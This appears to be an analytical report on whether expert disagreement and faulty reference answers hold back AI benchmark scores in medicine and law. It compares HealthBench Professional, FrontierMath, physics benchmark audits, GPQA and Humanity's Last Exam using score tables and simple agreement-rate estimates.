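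**Rewarding a match to the spread of expert answers.** Ye and colleagues suggest that where clinicians interpret a criterion differently, researchers could treat the correct answer as a distribution, but they did not test this. Rewarding each answer by the share of doctors who chose it would teach a model to give the majority's answer every time. If seven of ten doctors prefer drug A and three prefer drug B, a model that always answers A earns 0.70 on average, while one that answers A 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. To learn the spread, the model has to state a probability and earn a reward based on the Brier score. That reward is highest on average when the model gives drug A a probability of 70%. When researchers trained a model on the split votes of European judges, without reinforcement learning, its match to the judges barely improved.

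LEGIT based its reward on confirmed outcomes, and its model became more accurate. Medical outcomes are partly luck, since a patient with a 70% chance of returning to hospital may stay well. This error is random, so a Brier-type reward would still work, but it would need many patients. It would suit forecasts such as readmission, which hospital records can confirm. The records are a poorer guide to which of two treatments is better, because doctors may have given one mainly to sicker patients.

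## Whether medical and legal scores have stalled at the level of expert agreement

Disputed rewards can slow a model's learning, and disputed reference answers can hide some of what it has learned. If these effects are large, scores in medicine and law should rise more slowly than scores in mathematics and flatten near the level of expert agreement.

### The argument from checking

Jason Wei, who helped create HealthBench, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on the task. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely follows the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones meets all five. Finding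 a healthy diet does not, because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether that is good for people.

Only the agreement condition concerns expert disagreement. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, puts more weight on cost. If a person has to grade every attempt, the developer's budget limits the number of attempts, and harder subjects need more specialised graders. A program can grade as many attempts as the computers can produce. Automatic grading also lets a developer run a finished model on the same problem many times and keep an answer that passes, which no doctor could do with treatments for one patient.

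Toner also distinguishes a task that is easy to check from one that has a definite answer. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but only an experiment can reveal it. A poem that must satisfy certain constraints has no single right answer, yet anyone can check the constraints. Many diagnoses, like the chemical reaction, have a definite answer that is hard to check. A developer can have another model grade the quality of a legal analysis, but Toner considers it an open question whether the model's grades will match expert judgment.

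Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), describes the same idea in terms of practice, saying that a model learns a task well if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get a reward for each. Some medical work allows this. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, gives AI systems 100 tasks in a simulated health-record system. Programs check whether the AI has left the record in the right state, and rubrics assess its reasoning and documentation.

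Neither Wei nor Toner predicts that AI will stall in medicine and law. Toner's best guess is that training AI on checkable tasks will also improve it at many other tasks, which would then need only small sets of hand-graded examples.

### Scores since 2025

OpenAI reports that its own models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o3 scored 16%, 32% and 60% on HealthBench, according to the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, as reproduced in LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*. The 28-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is almost the same as the 29 points that o3 gained in Microsoft's test on cases with confirmed diagnoses. The two scales measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that expert disagreement held back the HealthBench scores.

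By 2026 HealthBench was too easy to show much progress. LLM Stats lists a score of 94.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to criteria that several physicians had endorsed. The score is far above the 77.5% rate at which two physicians agreed on whether a reply met such a criterion.

HealthBench Professional leaves more room for improvement. The table shows scores after the deduction for long replies. Physicians scored 43.7 on the same tasks, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*.

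| In use by | OpenAI model | Score | Anthropic model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | – | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | – | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 66.0 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.2 |

OpenAI produced the scores up to May 2026, including the one for Anthropic's model, and they are listed in Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*. The later scores come from two websites that collect benchmark results, LLM Reference and AnotherWrapper, whose leaderboard lists published scores. OpenAI also wrote the benchmark and chose its grader. Small differences between developers' test settings could move a score by a few points.

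By the autumn of 2026, the best model scored more than 25 points above the physicians. Six months earlier, it was reasonable to think that models had stalled at the physicians' level, because three OpenAI models in a row had scored within five points of it. Anthropic's Opus line rose from 47.0 for version 4.7 to 55.8 for 4.8, according to LLM Stats, and 65.6 for 5.5.

OpenAI published the benchmark in April 2026, shortly before the scores began to climb. Developers could study its rubrics, so some of the gain may come from tailoring replies to the rubrics rather than from better advice. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 overall, 11 points more than GPT-5.4 alone. The medical system MDIA rose from 52.2 to 62.7 across versions all dated May 2026. Unless its developers replaced the underlying model, its medical knowledge probably didn't improve that much in a month. Physicians could test whether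 the advice improved by blindly comparing replies from the spring and autumn models.

There is less evidence for law. Fan and colleagues scored GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at 56.9 on the Zurich law exams and GPT-5 at 70.2. Two models are too few to show a plateau. GPT-5's score is close to the 0.70 correlation between the experts' grades only by coincidence, because a correlation doesn't limit how many points an answer can earn.

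Mathematics scores rose much faster. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. On a corrected set, GPT-6 Astra achieved the later score, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

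### How much slowness disagreement could produce

The shrinkage factor gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose one expert's answers to yes-or-no questions are the reference, two experts agree at a rate A, and a model improves equally on all questions. If the experts' mistakes fall randomly across the questions, the benchmark shows a share √(2A − 1) of the model's true improvement. If each expert guesses on the hard questions and is right on the rest, the share is 2A − 1. The table converts these shares into the time a benchmark would need to show one year of steady improvement.

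| Judgment | Agreement rate | Months needed, scattered mistakes | Months needed, guesses on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an eye needs referral | 95.5% | 13 | 13 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply meets a criterion | 77.5% | 16 | 22 |
| Whether a French court applied an article | 66.6% | 21 | 36 |

Disagreement among experts could therefore make progress look between one-third slower and three times slower on the most disputed tasks, but hardly any slower in eye screening. The French figure is an extreme case because the researchers chose difficult passages. Using the majority opinion of three physicians as the reference would cut the 16 months to 13.

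The best score on FrontierMath rose by about 93 points in 14 months, while the best score on HealthBench Professional rose by 23 points in about the same time. Suppose expert disagreement alone caused this fourfold difference. If the experts' mistakes were scattered across all the questions, two experts would agree on only 53% of yes-or-no questions, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If they were instead guessing on the hard questions, they would agree on 62.5%.

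This comparison is crude, because a point on one benchmark doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a point on the other. HealthBench Professional also grades answers with rubrics instead of matching them to a physician's verdicts. The calculation ignores that noisy rewards could slow training, and it fails if a model copies mistakes that the experts share. Still, it suggests that most of the difference has another cause, such as the cost of grading or the nature of the tasks.

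### Wrong answers in mathematics

Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes mathematics as a field where computers can verify answers automatically. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the benchmark's software checks that answer. The check is only as reliable as the reference answer that mathematicians supplied.

Many of those answers were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Of the 50 Tier 4 problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. If the reference answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

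Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, so expert error is not peculiar to medicine. But Epoch could repair 92% of the faulty problems. Once someone points out a gap in a derivation, other mathematicians can check it and usually agree. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues recomputed the answers to medical scoring problems, they could not settle 160 of 1,047 test items.

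### Physicists who regraded the models' mistakes

If models had reached the limit set by expert disagreement, most of their remaining errors would be answers that some expert would also give. Checking this requires reading the wrong answers, because scores alone can't show it.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited six physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined problems in their own subfields. For four benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and for the other two they reviewed every question in the audit set. They then attributed each apparent error to one source.

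| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

In one problem, about the tension in a rope around three balls, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Another problem did not define the units of a magnetic interaction, and two standard conventions gave energies that differed by a factor of four. The physicists added the missing definition. The original question was incomplete, like the undated notes in the medical scoring problems, and experts who assumed different conventions would have disagreed on the answer.

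Correcting CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it from 61.0% to 87.2%. This increase is the most convincing because the researchers kept 49 of the problems and used the same grader before and after. On another set, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after they removed 86 of 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in earlier attempts, so removing them would have raised its score even if the questions had been sound.

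An expert would not defend many of the model's real mistakes. In one problem, it found the three correct numbers on all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In law, about three-quarters of the ensemble's errors on the French court passages contradicted both lawyers who first labelled the passages.

Physicians could regrade HealthBench Professional in the same way. For each criterion that the best models still fail, they would decide whether the reply was bad, the grader was wrong, or a colleague would not have required the criterion. If a large share fell in the last group, that would support the claim that disagreement limits the scores.

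### GPQA keeps the questions experts agree on

Benchmark designers can also avoid disputes through their choice of questions. GPQA contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

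GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, contains 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on these when the benchmark came out, compared with 25% for random guessing. Later models have scored substantially higher.

Keeping only the questions where both validators match the answer key removes nearly all random errors in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of the original questions, and each validator finds the true answer 74% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other options at random. Both validators will match a correct key 55% of the time but a wrong one less than 1% of the time, so fewer than one in 600 of the remaining questions would have a wrong key.

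Audits have found more doubtful questions than that. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable because the study's experts disagreed with the question writers. If all seven answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. The experts may also have shared some of the question writers' mistakes, which this check would miss.

Models' answers can help find questions with doubtful answer keys but cannot establish whether a key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 GPQA questions on which stronger models tended to converge on an answer other than the key. Either a wrong key or a tempting wrong option would produce this pattern. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes three suspect questions that researchers checked by hand. One probably has a wrong key, one is ambiguous,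 and the third has a wrong option that misled the models.

The filter makes GPQA Diamond cleaner but less representative. A set of biopsies chosen the same way would leave out much of the atypia, the category in which pathologists most need help.

### Humanity's Last Exam collects disputed ones

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, used nearly the opposite filter. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong. If 5% of the submitted questions had a wrong answer key, and a model answered 80% of the sound questions correctly, only a fifth of the sound questions would pass the filter. Nearly all the questions with wrong keys would pass, because the model's answer would rarely match the key. Wrong keys would then make up about 21% of the exam.

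The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were unlikely to catch every wrong answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published evidence. One answer key allowed staff an hour to use a single-dose ampoule after opening it, but FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as giving that hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules. A pharmacist could settle this by reading the standard, so the question has a correct answer and the error was in the key.

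*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the exam, estimates expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between this estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from different ways of counting disputes.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Among the questions that failed their first check, reviewers judged the answer wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine, and were rarely unable to decide. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of such questions. By this measure, questions in biology and medicine were about as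 easy to settle as those in mathematics.

However, whether a question is labeled "uncertain" depends partly on who reviews it. Ansari and colleagues' physicists gave a definite verdict on every physics question they audited from the same exam. Zhai and colleagues also put questions from fields where answers are hard to verify in the uncertain group by default, so their count overstates how many questions have no answer.

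The repairs raised scores by 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%. More than half of each model's answers were still marked wrong, so faulty keys explained only part of the low scores in early 2026. However, some of the remaining errors are in the uncertain group.

### Whether newer models gain on disputed questions

If disagreement were the main obstacle, newer models would improve on questions that experts agree about but not on the others. Testing this requires the experts' separate opinions on each question and the results of several generations of models on the same questions. HealthBench Professional has only adjudicated rubrics, which don't record the experts' disagreements.

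Zhai and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of two model generations on questions whose wording or answer they had repaired. Before the repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the answer key on 14.2% of these questions and its successor, Opus 4.6, on 20.0%. After the repairs, they scored 48.2% and 50.2%. The newer model gained about 6 points on the faulty versions but only 2 on the corrected ones, the reverse of the prediction.

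Opus 4.6 may have been better at guessing what badly worded questions meant, since some repairs changed only the wording, not the answer key. The exam's published answers, including the wrong ones, may also have been in its training data. The difference could also be a reporting error, because the original scores for Opus 4.5 are identical to those for an unrelated model, Qwen3-Max.

Public data would allow a better test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives right-or-wrong results for 19 models on 1,792 of the questions, although 61% of the model-question pairs are missing. Researchers could match these results to Zhai and colleagues' three groups and compare how fast newer models improved on the sound questions and on the uncertain ones. They would still need a trustworthy answer key for the uncertain questions, or the comparison would measure only how well models predict the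 original question writers' answers.
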